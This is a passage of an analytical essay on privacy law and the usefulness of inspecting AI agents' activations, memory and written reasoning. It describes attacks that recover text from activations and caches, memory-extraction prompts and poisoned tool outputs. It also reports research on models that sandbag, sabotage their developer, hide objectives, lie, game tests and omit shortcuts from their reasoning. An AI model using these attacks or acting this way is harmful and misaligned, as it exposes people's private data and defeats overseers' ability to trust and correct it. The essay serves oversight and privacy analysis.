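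Agencies can easily meet the legal test for such demands. Since the Supreme Court's 1950 decision in *United States v. Morton Salt*, American courts have generally enforced them if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. A company can object that compliance would be unduly burdensome, but the agency does not have to show that a less intrusive request would not have worked as well. If an agency obtained an AI agent's logs this way, federal law would generally require it to keep them confidential, but the people named in the logs would have no general right to learn that the agency had them.

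## What do an agent's memory and activations reveal about other people?

An overseer who opens the clinic's action log or its agent's memory obviously reads about the patient. Activations can also expose private information, even though they are millions of unlabelled numbers. Someone who has both the activations and the model's weights can often work out the exact words of an email the model has read. They may also be able to extract the model's guesses about things the writer didn't mention. An overseer who asks for activations to avoid opening anyone's email might therefore still be able to recover what it says.

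### Recovering the email from the numbers

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, two different texts produce different final activations at the last token. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. The theorem covers the standard design of language model, in which the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it.

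The proof starts with two texts and the squared distance between their last-token activations, which depends on the model's weights. Every component of the model is real-analytic, a strict form of smoothness, so the distance is either zero for every choice of weights or zero only on a set of choices with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that give the two texts different activations. Developers start training from random weights, which have zero probability of falling in the zero-volume set. Training steps cannot compress a region with volume into a set without it, so the trained model also gives the two texts different activations with probability one. Because there are finitely many texts up to a given length, this holds for every pair of them at once, which makes the model injective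 on those texts.

The researchers also searched for counterexamples. They ran 100,000 texts through six models, compared about five billion pairs of activations, and found no matches. They then took the ten texts with the closest activations, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no matches.

Injectivity means that only one text fits the activations, and the paper's algorithm, SIPIT, finds it by working from left to right. Suppose the patient's email begins "Please move my appointment". The activations at the first token depend on that token alone, so the algorithm tries candidates until "Please" reproduces the observed activations. It then keeps "Please" and repeats the process for each later token. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 500-token email needs at most 64 million trials, whereas the number of possible emails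 of that length has more than 2,500 digits. In practice, the algorithm needs far fewer trials because it uses gradients, which indicate the direction of a better match.

Nikolaou and colleagues recovered 100 texts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small, an old, tiny model, without error and in an average of 28 seconds per text. They also recovered 50 ten-token texts from compressed versions of two larger models. The slower one, Llama-3.1-8B, took about nine minutes per text. At that rate, recovering the patient's email would take around seven and a half hours on one chip, or longer if each trial slows as the text grows. A casual snoop would find that tedious, but it would not stop a litigant or a thief.

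The algorithm needs the weights and the activations at every position in one layer, so the text is much harder to recover if an overseer stores only the last token's activations. The theorem implies that even those identify the text, but the paper offers no efficient way to recover it from them. Rounding the activations helps a little. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found no pairs of texts with matching activations in Llama and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, and a small number at 4 bits. The most similar texts also became harder to tell apart as they grew longer, but a few ambiguous pairs would not protect most patients.

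A second method, described in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026), used the last layer of GPT-2 to recover 66.9 percent of ten-token web texts exactly, and 97.5 percent with a longer search and more candidates. Most failures were on common function words, while content words were recovered almost perfectly. A reconstruction of the clinic's email might therefore lose a "the" but would probably keep "antidepressant". The method can also detect its own errors without access to the original text, because a wrong token fails to reproduce the target numbers.

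An overseer may not need to capture activations separately, because the software that runs a model already caches some intermediate results. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) describes three ways to reconstruct a user's input from that cache. An attacker can use the model's weights to calculate the input from the cache, or generate caches for candidate texts and compare them with the original. The simplest way is to append an instruction such as "Repeat the previous content" and let the model print what it has processed. Engineers have tried to protect the cache by scrambling it with secret transformations, but *When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) breaks one such scheme. The attacker must be able to read the scrambled cache and submit requests under the same secret settings as the victim. The attack recovers the words in each block of text, and a language model then has to guess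 their order.

Deleting the sensitive passage from a cache may not be enough either. In a small test reported in *KV-Repurpose* (2026), researchers put a family name in one part of a prompt and cached only the part that followed. When they reused this cache to answer a question, 35 of 100 names resurfaced. Later tokens' activations contain information from earlier tokens, so an overseer who cuts the brother's name out of a recording may leave traces of it in the rest.

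### What the patient never wrote

Activations also contain a model's estimates about the person writing. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a Llama model. On invented conversations, the probes were right 94 to 98 percent of the time. The researchers then showed 19 volunteers the probes' guesses live as they chatted with the model. After six turns, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78 percent of the time on average. They were less accurate for women than for men, and five participants said seeing them was uncomfortable.

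*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reanalysed the invented conversations on which the probes scored highly and found that the users' wording alone predicted all four attributes almost as well. For age, both methods scored 98 percent. The probes may just have picked up cues that any reader of the text could have used, which weakens the claim that the model builds a picture of its user. But this does not protect the patient. If her wording gives away her age, a probe can still extract it, and it can do the same for every email the clinic receives without anyone reading them.

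Probes do worse on real conversations. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) generally found scores below 0.3 on such conversations, where 1 is perfect, although the probes usually beat simple guessing in some of the model's later layers. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, suggest one reason for the gap. Probes trained on explicit statements about the user scored 0.98 or more on similar statements, but only about 0.4 on natural conversations.

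Holmov and colleagues asked three models multiple-choice questions about the users in tens of thousands of conversations, many of them real, and trained probes to predict the models' answers from activations. The 13 attributes included income, political orientation and emotional state, which had options such as stressed, angry and sad. The probes scored around 0.7 on natural conversations. They measure what the model infers about a user, which may be false. When the researchers decoded the average user, all three models defaulted to a middle-income European man with no political orientation.

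An agent's inference about someone can harm that person if it is wrong and an overseer treats it as fact. But overseers may need to examine such inferences to learn why a model refuses some people and helps others. When Holmov and colleagues shifted one model's estimate of the user's intent from hostile to benign, its refusal rate for the same harmful requests fell from 98 to 62 percent.

These experiments all concern the person typing, and none tested whether a probe could read the mood or income of someone the user only mentions, such as the patient's brother. Text recovery isn't limited to the user, because it returns the brother's hospital stay along with everything else in the email.

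### What memory gives away

Recovering text from activations takes skill and computing power, but agent memory is usually stored as readable text in a database, so an overseer with access can read it directly. Most experiments therefore measure how much of the memory leaks to people without that access.

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (Wang et al., 2025) reports attacks on two agents, one that answers clinicians' questions about health records and one that shops on a simulated website. Each had 200 past queries in memory. For each new request, the agent looks up the three or four most similar past queries and gives them to the model as examples, no matter who wrote them. The attackers, who could only type requests, claimed to have lost the examples and asked for them back. Thirty such prompts extracted 50 queries from the health agent and 26 from the shopping agent.

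The prompts had to suit the agent. The shopping agent could only search and click, so the attackers told it to enter the old queries in the search box. Without such directions, they extracted only six queries. Extraction also depended on how the agent searched its memory. The health agent normally compared queries by their spelling. When the researchers made it compare them by meaning, the number of extracted queries fell from 50 to 20.

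Wang and colleagues' agents pooled everyone's queries, and *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites other work that likewise traced leaks between users to pooled retrieval. Giving each user a separate memory would avoid this pooling, but *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) shows that separate memories can still leak through the tools an agent uses. A malicious tool returns text containing a hidden instruction, the agent stores it, and the instruction keeps extracting the user's records in later sessions. A compromised calendar service could do this at the clinic.

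Agents also disclose memories without any attacker, by using a true fact in the wrong context. *HEAMS* (2026) tested this on 729 tasks, each with some details the agent could share and others it should withhold. An agent with no memory disclosed 1.2 percent of the forbidden details. With memory and no special safeguard, five configurations disclosed between 35 and 53 percent. One of them fell from 35 to 17 percent when it could recall only what a task required, though it also used slightly fewer of the permitted details. The agent without memory was helpful and leaked nothing in 33 percent of tasks, more than any of the five unprotected configurations.

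Ordinary retraining can make the problem worse. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) tested models using invented profiles of 100 or more attributes and tasks such as applying for a bank loan, where medical history is irrelevant. After fine-tuning that looked harmless, models became worse at distinguishing the memories a task needed from those they shouldn't use. If the clinic's agent passes an inspection in March, that result may therefore be little evidence about the updated version in June.

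The privacy risk grows further when several people share an agent's memory. In *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several users, adding a mix of private and shared memory let agents complete 14 to 25 percentage points more of their work. But it also raised the rate at which information reached people who were not supposed to see it from 15–28 percent to 36–50 percent, depending on how firmly the instructions stressed privacy. The clinic's agent made the same kind of mistake when it used the patient's note to answer her mother.

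An overseer who wants to catch such mistakes has to compare what the agent disclosed with what it remembered and who that information came from. The action log shows that the agent mentioned the missing driver to the mother. Only the memory shows that the agent learned this from her daughter's email, and the line that shows it also contains the private information.

### People who never dealt with the agent

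The patient's brother has no contract with the clinic, the developer or the calendar company, and he has never seen a privacy notice from any of them. Giving each user a separate memory doesn't protect him, because his hospital stay belongs in his sister's record. A screen where users can review and delete what an agent remembers wouldn't help him either, because he isn't a user.

*Data protection and privacy risks*, part of the work on agentic AI by the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, uses the term "invisible processing" for data use that people don't know about. The duty to be transparent applies even when an organisation has no direct relationship with the person. The ICO expects agents to make transparency harder, since they may seek out new information or reuse old information in ways nobody planned. They may also infer sensitive facts during tasks that seem unrelated to those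 facts.

Like the Commission, the clinic could argue that informing everyone mentioned in its mailbox would take disproportionate effort. This argument has some merit. Notifying the brother would mean searching the emails for relatives, working out who they are and finding their addresses, which would intrude on them more than leaving the line alone. When the brother leaves hospital, though, he won't know to correct the line saying that his sister has no driver unless someone has notified him. The ICO warns that an inaccurate entry in an agent's memory can affect many later decisions.

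His position is weaker still when a private person runs the agent. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activity, so he has no claim under it against his sister if she lets an agent sort her inbox. It still covers the agent provider's own processing, but he is even less likely to know which company that is.

The inspection may expose the brother as much as it exposes the user, but he can't negotiate its terms, as a developer can, or even switch to another service, as the user can.

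### Is it legally personal data?

The GDPR limits who may store or inspect activations only if they are personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The note in the agent's memory is personal data because the clinic knows whose note it is, and it also counts as health data. An inference that the patient is depressed may count as health data too, even if no email mentions depression. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the EU Court of Justice held that information from which a sensitive fact can be deduced gets the same protection as information that reveals the fact directly.

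It is less certain whether activations are personal data. The most relevant judgment is the Court's in *EDPS v SRB*, from September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that winds up failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key. The Court held that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people behind them. But the Board could identify them, so it had to judge its duty to inform them from its own position at the time it collected the comments, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify anyone.

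On this reasoning, the same activations could be personal data for one overseer and not for another. The developer has the weights and can run SIPIT, so a full recording of the activations from the patient's email is hard to distinguish legally from the email itself. A court-appointed expert who received the recording without the weights would have a better argument that it is anonymous for them. That argument fails if the expert could download the weights because the model is open-weight, or could reasonably obtain them from the developer. Replacing the patient's name with a code before the model reads the email, much as litigants de-identify chat logs, would help only if the remaining details didn't identify her.

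Nikolaou and colleagues go further and argue that any system that stores or transmits these activations handles the user's verbatim text and should carry the same legal duties. That seems right for complete recordings held by someone with the model's weights, the case their experiments tested. But the claim is too broad for a single rounded vector that nobody yet knows how to reverse.

Regulators have paid more attention to models' weights than to their activations. In 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner took the view that a language model's weights do not contain personal data. That December the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, advised authorities in its Opinion 28/2024 to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting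 that data, directly or through queries, is insignificant, given all the means reasonably likely to be used. Neither authority addressed activations. If regulators applied the Board's test to them, a complete recording of a model's activations would fail wherever the weights were accessible.

### What remains when only a score is kept

An overseer can run a probe while the agent works, keep only the probe's score and discard the activations. This removes far more information than compressing the activations does. Holmov and colleagues compressed one layer's activations 32-fold, to 128 numbers, and could still read all 13 user attributes almost as well as before.

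In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied newer models that replace part of the cache with a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that every new token updates. They kept 8,192 of one model's 4.7 million numbers, under 0.2 percent, and reduced each to a whole number from 0 to 8. They then tried to identify private facts about invented people, choosing among four possible values for each fact. For one fact, they were right 84 percent of the time in one run and 89 percent in another, against 25 percent by chance. After 24 further turns of conversation on public matters, they were still right 42 percent of the time, twice the rate for matched conversations without the fact. In a second model, 32 well-chosen numbers were enough to identify a fact 75 percent of the time. The models were small, and guessing among four options is much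 easier than recovering an email, but the results show that a tiny sample of the state can still contain sensitive information.

By contrast, a single score stored in 16 bits cannot reliably identify even one token, let alone a 500-token email. It can take at most 65,536 values, about half the number of tokens in Llama's vocabulary. A score for every token could reveal more, since 500 of them can hold 8,000 bits. None of these studies tested whether such a series reveals any of the text.

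A score reveals the property its probe measures and whatever the overseer stores beside it. Suppose the clinic keeps the line "session 4471, Monday 9:12, deception 0.03". The clinic can connect the session to the patient, but the score describes the agent, so she could reasonably be indifferent to it. A lawyer might even argue that the score doesn't relate to her unless somebody uses it to make a decision about her. If the probe measured the patient's sadness instead, an equally short line would give the clinic information about her mental health that her email never stated.

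## Does looking inside an agent tell overseers more than watching what it does?

A deception score of 0.03 contains almost no information about the patient, but the clinic can justify recording it only if it helps distinguish honest sessions from deceptive ones. This requirement is the suitability step of the proportionality test. Courts usually require only that a measure make a real contribution to its aim, even if it often fails.

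Experiments suggest that access to a model's internals can help investigators find its hidden aims. But probes trained to detect deception do much worse on lies unlike their training examples. For many everyday questions, an agent's action log is also better evidence than any of its activations.

### How a probe works

To train a probe, researchers need activations labelled as honest or deceptive. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes a standard method. Researchers instruct a model either to be honest or to deceive, add an unfinished factual statement, and record one layer's activations at the last five tokens. They then fit a classifier that separates the two groups.

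The simplest probe uses the difference between two averages. Suppose a layer produced only two numbers, or activations, per token, averaging (1, 2) for honest examples and (3, 1) for deceptive ones. Subtracting the honest average from the deceptive one gives (2, −1). To score a new token, the probe multiplies the token's activations by these two numbers and adds the results. The honest average scores 2×1 − 1×2 = 0 and the deceptive average scores 2×3 − 1×1 = 5. A new token with activations (2.5, 1) scores 4, which is closer to 5 than to 0, so it looks deceptive. A real probe does the same with thousands of activations per token.

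When the model answers a user, the probe scores each token of the answer and averages the scores. The overseer flags any answer whose average exceeds a threshold. Cooney and colleagues ran the probe on answers to ordinary requests and set their threshold at the score that only 1 percent of those answers exceeded. An overseer who uses that threshold accepts about ten false alarms per thousand ordinary answers.

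They also built a probe that uses a follow-up question. After each answer, they ask the model whether it lied in its last message, and the probe scores the activations at the token where the model replies yes or no. The probe does not use the reply itself, so it can flag a lie that the model denies.

Neither method guarantees that the probe has learned to detect deception. In the standard training set, every deceptive example follows an instruction to deceive, so the probe may partly learn to detect the instruction. An agent with a hidden aim of its own would have no such instruction.

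### Turning activations into words

A probe detects only the property researchers trained it to detect. An overseer who doesn't yet know what to look for needs a broader tool, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested several. One of these, the logit lens, takes activations from a middle layer and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's activations into a prediction of the next word. This produces a list of likely next words, based on the model's computation up to that layer.

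A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks each token's activations into features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. For the patient's email, the active features might have labels such as "side effects of medication" and "rescheduling". An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary sentences.

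None of these tools produces a transcript of the model's thinking. A feature's label is a guess, and an oracle can be wrong like any other language model. Sheshadri and colleagues found the raw output too long and noisy for their AI investigator to use, so they filtered it in several stages. In one stage, a language model discarded tokens whose features shared no common theme.

If an overseer ran these tools on the patient's email, even the feature labels would reveal roughly what she wrote. An overseer looking for a hidden aim could often use generic prompts instead, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with a set of 50.

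### What the auditing games found

In an auditing game, one group of researchers plants a flaw in a model and another group tries to find it. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model exploited systematic biases in reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, and concealed that it was doing so. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues note that access to the weights and training data led to success, while the team limited to an API failed.

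This is good evidence that deeper access helps, but it doesn't show how much the activations contributed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders but also searched the training data and tried unusual prompts. Only one team lacked the deeper access, and it might have failed for other reasons.

The UK's AI Security Institute ran a game in which one team created models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests, and another team tried ten ways of detecting them. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access was not enough. That is plausible, because a model that hides an ability can look the same from the outside as one that lacks it.

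*AuditBench* is a much larger comparison, though AI investigators replaced the human teams. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 hidden behaviours in four ways, producing 56 models. One model flattered its users, for example, and another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator could chat with each model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

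It succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with chat alone. The best tool, which was black-box, raised that to 58.0 percent. This tool used a second model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. The next two best tools were also black-box.

The white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on those with the stronger training against confession. Altering activations to make models more honest was the least successful approach, reducing overall success to 22.3 percent. The altered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false confessions.

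Results for individual behaviours varied even more. In one set of runs, the target was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. Chat alone found this once in 16 runs, a sparse autoencoder eight times and an activation oracle 14 times. Two black-box tools found it 15 times. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and no white-box tool helped to find this. A black-box tool found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs by making the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the investigator to the behaviour.

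These results understate what activations contain, because the investigator sometimes had the evidence and missed it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that just returned the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder produced features about competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles. The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger model might have followed up on those features. On the other hand, the researchers had planted each behaviour through narrow extra training, which may leave clearer traces in the activations than a flaw that developed gradually.

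For suitability, it is enough that white-box tools helped with some models. The strong results from black-box tools matter more at the necessity step.

Overseers who watch an agent also get evidence only about how it behaves in the settings where they watch it. In a 2026 study of its own audits, Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data or damaging code. The models did this during Anthropic's internal work but generally not elsewhere. A customer could have watched one for months without seeing anything wrong.

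Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and their activations can provide evidence of this that is hard to get any other way. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers found and suppressed activation patterns associated with being tested, and the model then misbehaved more in some of the tests. Watching the unaltered model could not have shown how much its good behaviour depended on recognising a test.

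### Lies that detectors miss

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a deception probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2 percent.

Black-box detectors may detect deception nearly as well as white-box probes. Goyal and colleagues cite a comparison in which the probes only weakly outperformed them. They also describe Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies and honest answers from open-weight models. Existing detectors systematically failed on some of its lies, especially where the transcript alone did not reveal the lie, which is where an overseer would most want the activations to help. Cooney and colleagues report that both probes and a detector based on the probabilities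 of a model's replies had close to chance accuracy on Liars' Bench in many settings.

One difficulty is knowing whether a model is lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may only repeat it as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. They therefore trained 13 models that stated a belief in their written reasoning and denied it in their answers. One assumed that its user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating a sentence into French, but when asked whether the user was male or female, it replied that it had no information.

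They then compared detectors on these models and on ordinary models that were instructed to lie. The table gives median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | What it uses | Lies on instruction | Trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Follow-up probe | Activations when the model says whether it lied | 0.81 | 0.65 |
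| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of yes and no on 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A score of 0.65 could mean that a probe catches half the lies and wrongly flags a fifth of the honest answers. The standard probe scored only 0.52, but when given one lie and one honest answer, it ranked the lie higher about 75 percent of the time. Much of its failure therefore seems to come from a threshold that did not carry over from ordinary requests. An overseer could use the probe's ratings to decide which sessions to check first, but should not rely on them alone to decide whether an agent lied.

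The two probes also failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues gave the unaltered models written instructions to keep the same secret about the user's gender, the follow-up probe scored 0.85, so training the secret into the model probably caused that probe's decline. The standard probe was near chance even then, so it seems never to have been able to detect that kind of lie.

Larger and more varied training sets have not solved this problem. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of models and trained whole models, instead of small probes, to recognise their own lies. On kinds of lie that were in the training data, the chance that a detector scored a lie above an honest answer rose from 60 to 95 percent. On new kinds, it was only 70 to 75 percent. Detectors trained on other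 lies were almost useless against sandbagging. The researchers suspect that the detectors learned surface features of each setting, such as a habit of agreeing with the user.

They also suggest that a model may be unable to report the real cause of its answer. In one experiment, a star marked a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, and the model chose it. When asked why, it gave a plausible argument about the subject and never mentioned the star. If the part of the model that writes the explanation has no information about the star's influence, it isn't concealing anything, and a detector that relies on the model's knowledge of its own lies would have nothing to detect.

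Using a probe can also be worse than having none. After a lie-detection contest in July 2026, EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* reported that all five linear probes it tested gave inverted results on at least one new dataset. An overseer who relied on a probe in such a case would trust the sessions that most needed scrutiny.

Detectors that use only text have similar problems. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, describes one sandbagging detector that caught 89 percent of cases when the honest and deceptive texts came from different models. It caught 2 percent when both came from the same model, because it had learned to recognise which model wrote the text.

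Cooney and colleagues tested 31 models of very different sizes and found that all their detectors worked better on more capable models, but only when the models had been told to lie. They conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may still be useful as one part of an audit. An overseer can therefore reasonably argue that a probe is suitable for choosing which sessions to inspect more closely, but a developer cannot reasonably offer a low deception score as proof that its agent is honest.

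### Is the written reasoning enough?

Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on lies that a model had been trained to tell. The most accurate detector, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, was another AI model that read the first model's written reasoning as well as its answers. However, the researchers kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning, which gave an advantage to any detector that read it.

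Other evidence suggests that overseers can learn much more from an agent's written reasoning and actions together than from its actions alone. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes 2025 research by OpenAI on agents that cheated by ending software tests early so that the tests appeared to pass. A monitor given only the actions caught 60 percent of these cases, while one also given the reasoning caught 95 percent.

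A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of how it reaches its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about one time in four, according to Naru News.

Training can make an agent's written reasoning a less reliable record of what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning a high score without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results: the model's mentions of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, signs of shortcuts in its solutions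 rose by 26 percent, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

A monitor that relied only on the reasoning would have missed about one shortcut in nine at the start of training and more than one in three at the end. If the total number of shortcuts rose by 26 percent, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the reasoning in view, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the omissions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the episode to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

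An overseer who wants to rely on an agent's written reasoning should therefore ask the developer whether training ever penalised that reasoning. The answer affects how reliable the reasoning is as evidence, and the developer can give it without exposing anyone's correspondence. If training did penalise the reasoning, the case for examining activations is stronger, although nobody has yet shown that a probe would reliably catch what the reasoning leaves out.

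### Which layer suits which question

| Question | Actions | Written reasoning | Agent memory | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model have a hidden aim? | Useful if tests cover the right situations | Useful unless training has penalised it | Rarely useful | Useful for leads, too weak for proof |
| What caused an incident? | Essential | Often the best clue to motive | Essential if an earlier session mattered | Useful if investigators can rerun the model |
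| Does the agent discriminate? | Best evidence, given enough cases | May suggest a reason | Shows what the agent had stored | May show what the model inferred about someone |
| Did the agent leak data? | Shows what it disclosed | May explain why | Shows where the information came from | Little use so far |

The case for white-box access is strongest when overseers are looking for hidden aims, but a search that finds nothing proves little, because investigators cannot easily tell whether they have caught everything. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* names this as one of two major weaknesses of audits, along with the large amount of researchers' time they take. An overseer can reasonably ask for probes and activation oracles to generate leads, and then try to confirm each lead by testing the model's behaviour.

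Investigators of an incident start with the log and the written reasoning, as the outsiders who examined the Hugging Face breach did. The original activations are usually gone by then. But if the operator kept the complete text and the developer kept the weights, investigators can closely reproduce the activations by running the text through the model again. They can also alter those activations and see whether the behaviour changes, which tests an explanation more directly than reading the log. This requires the operator to store every email in full, which increases the privacy risk to the people in them.

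None of that would help much at the clinic, because the agent was not trying to deceive anyone when it used the patient's note to answer her mother. Even a perfect deception probe would have detected nothing unusual.

Discrimination depends mainly on outcomes. If the clinic suspects that its agent gives patients with foreign names later appointments, it can compare waiting times or send the agent pairs of invented emails that differ only in the name. Goyal and colleagues found that more data and computing power improved fairness audits more than deeper access did. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) notes that outside researchers usually have only black-box access, and includes detecting bias among the tasks they can do with it.

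Vadlamani and colleagues also recount a dispute that deeper inspection would not have settled. American courts used a tool called COMPAS to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. The developer replied that the tool was fair under a different definition, calibration, which requires a given risk score to correspond to the same rate of reoffending in each group. Both sides relied on the same data but disagreed about what fairness required.

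Activations might show that the clinic's model had inferred a patient's ethnicity, but they wouldn't be enough to show that the inference affected her appointment. If waiting times differ between ethnic groups, the clinic has a problem to fix even if nobody can find such an inference.

Whether a message leaks data also depends on facts outside the model. Whether the mother was entitled to know about the missing driver depends on the family and the clinic's rules. If the patient had told the receptionist in person that her mother could know everything, the same message would have been harmless, and the model's activations would have been exactly the same.

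## When would a less intrusive measure work as well?

An overseer who shows that inspecting an agent's internals helps must also show that it is necessary, because a less intrusive measure might work as well. Less intrusive measures are often enough to learn how an agent generally behaves, since invented emails, samples and summaries can show that. They are much worse for finding out what happened in a particular session.

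### Trading access for data and computing power

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues measured how far an auditor can replace access to a model's internals with other resources. They varied how much of the model the auditor could see, the number of queries allowed, and the auditor's computing power, which they measured by the size of the probe.

For each task, they trained a probe at every combination of the three. The lowest level of access was the model's output alone. Higher levels added its confidence scores, then the activations of its hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output. They ran each combination 64 times with different random starts and different draws of data. They drew curves through the combinations that performed equally well, like contour lines on a map. If a curve connects high access and little data with low access and plenty of data, an auditor can use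 more data in place of some access without losing accuracy.

The fairness task was to estimate how much a model's average predictions differed between two groups. In the manipulation task, the probe had to detect whether a developer had answered an auditor's query honestly or had substituted the model's response to a different input. In the lie-detection task, it had to detect whether replies from four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters were lies. The other two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs and three hidden layers, 1,650 of them for fairness and 1,500 for manipulation.

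| Task | More access | More data | More computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness (average error, lower is better) | Cuts the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cuts it by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Cuts it by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Manipulation (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Adds about 0.19 in total | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Lie detection (same scale) | Adds 0.13 with one hidden layer, then 0.01 or less per layer | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 |

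Access mattered little for measuring fairness because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which an auditor can calculate from the outputs alone. Access was decisive for detecting manipulation. A yes-or-no prediction gives no sign of which input produced it, and probes that saw only predictions stayed at 0.50 however much data they had. A developer would also find it much harder to fake several layers of activations than to fake one answer.

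The access an auditor needed also depended on how carefully the developer cheated. Goyal and colleagues chose false responses whose confidence matched that of honest ones. When they skipped this precaution in a side experiment, confidence scores alone allowed near-perfect detection.

For detecting lies, almost all the benefit of access to hidden layers came from the one nearest the output. A probe with that layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92 on average, slightly better than the 0.90 for a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With both the layer and 3,000 transcripts, the average was 0.98. But whether a hidden layer made up for having fewer transcripts depended on the model. For Mistral, the probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the probe with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. For Qwen, the same probes scored 0.88 and 0.98.

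These scores are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. On other kinds, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. For one kind, in which a model deliberately chose the wrong answer to a hazardous question, adding hidden layers made the probes slightly worse.

### What an overseer would have to show

Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules on audits should specify access, data and computing power together. In legal terms, an overseer who demands internals should have to show that more queries or computing power would not be enough. A regulator that wanted activations to check the clinic's agent for discrimination would struggle to show this. One that suspected a developer of faking its answers would have a much better case. For lie detection, the results could justify asking for one layer's activations, but hardly every layer's.

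The evidence is too limited to justify fixed entitlements. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers, and the third used benchmark questions instead of an agent at work. Goyal and colleagues also point out that other audit methods might do better with the same resources.

Drawing these curves also requires full access, including the disputed access to internals, and usually only the developer has that. A developer who argues that black-box access is enough could reasonably be required to run the comparison on its own model and show the result.

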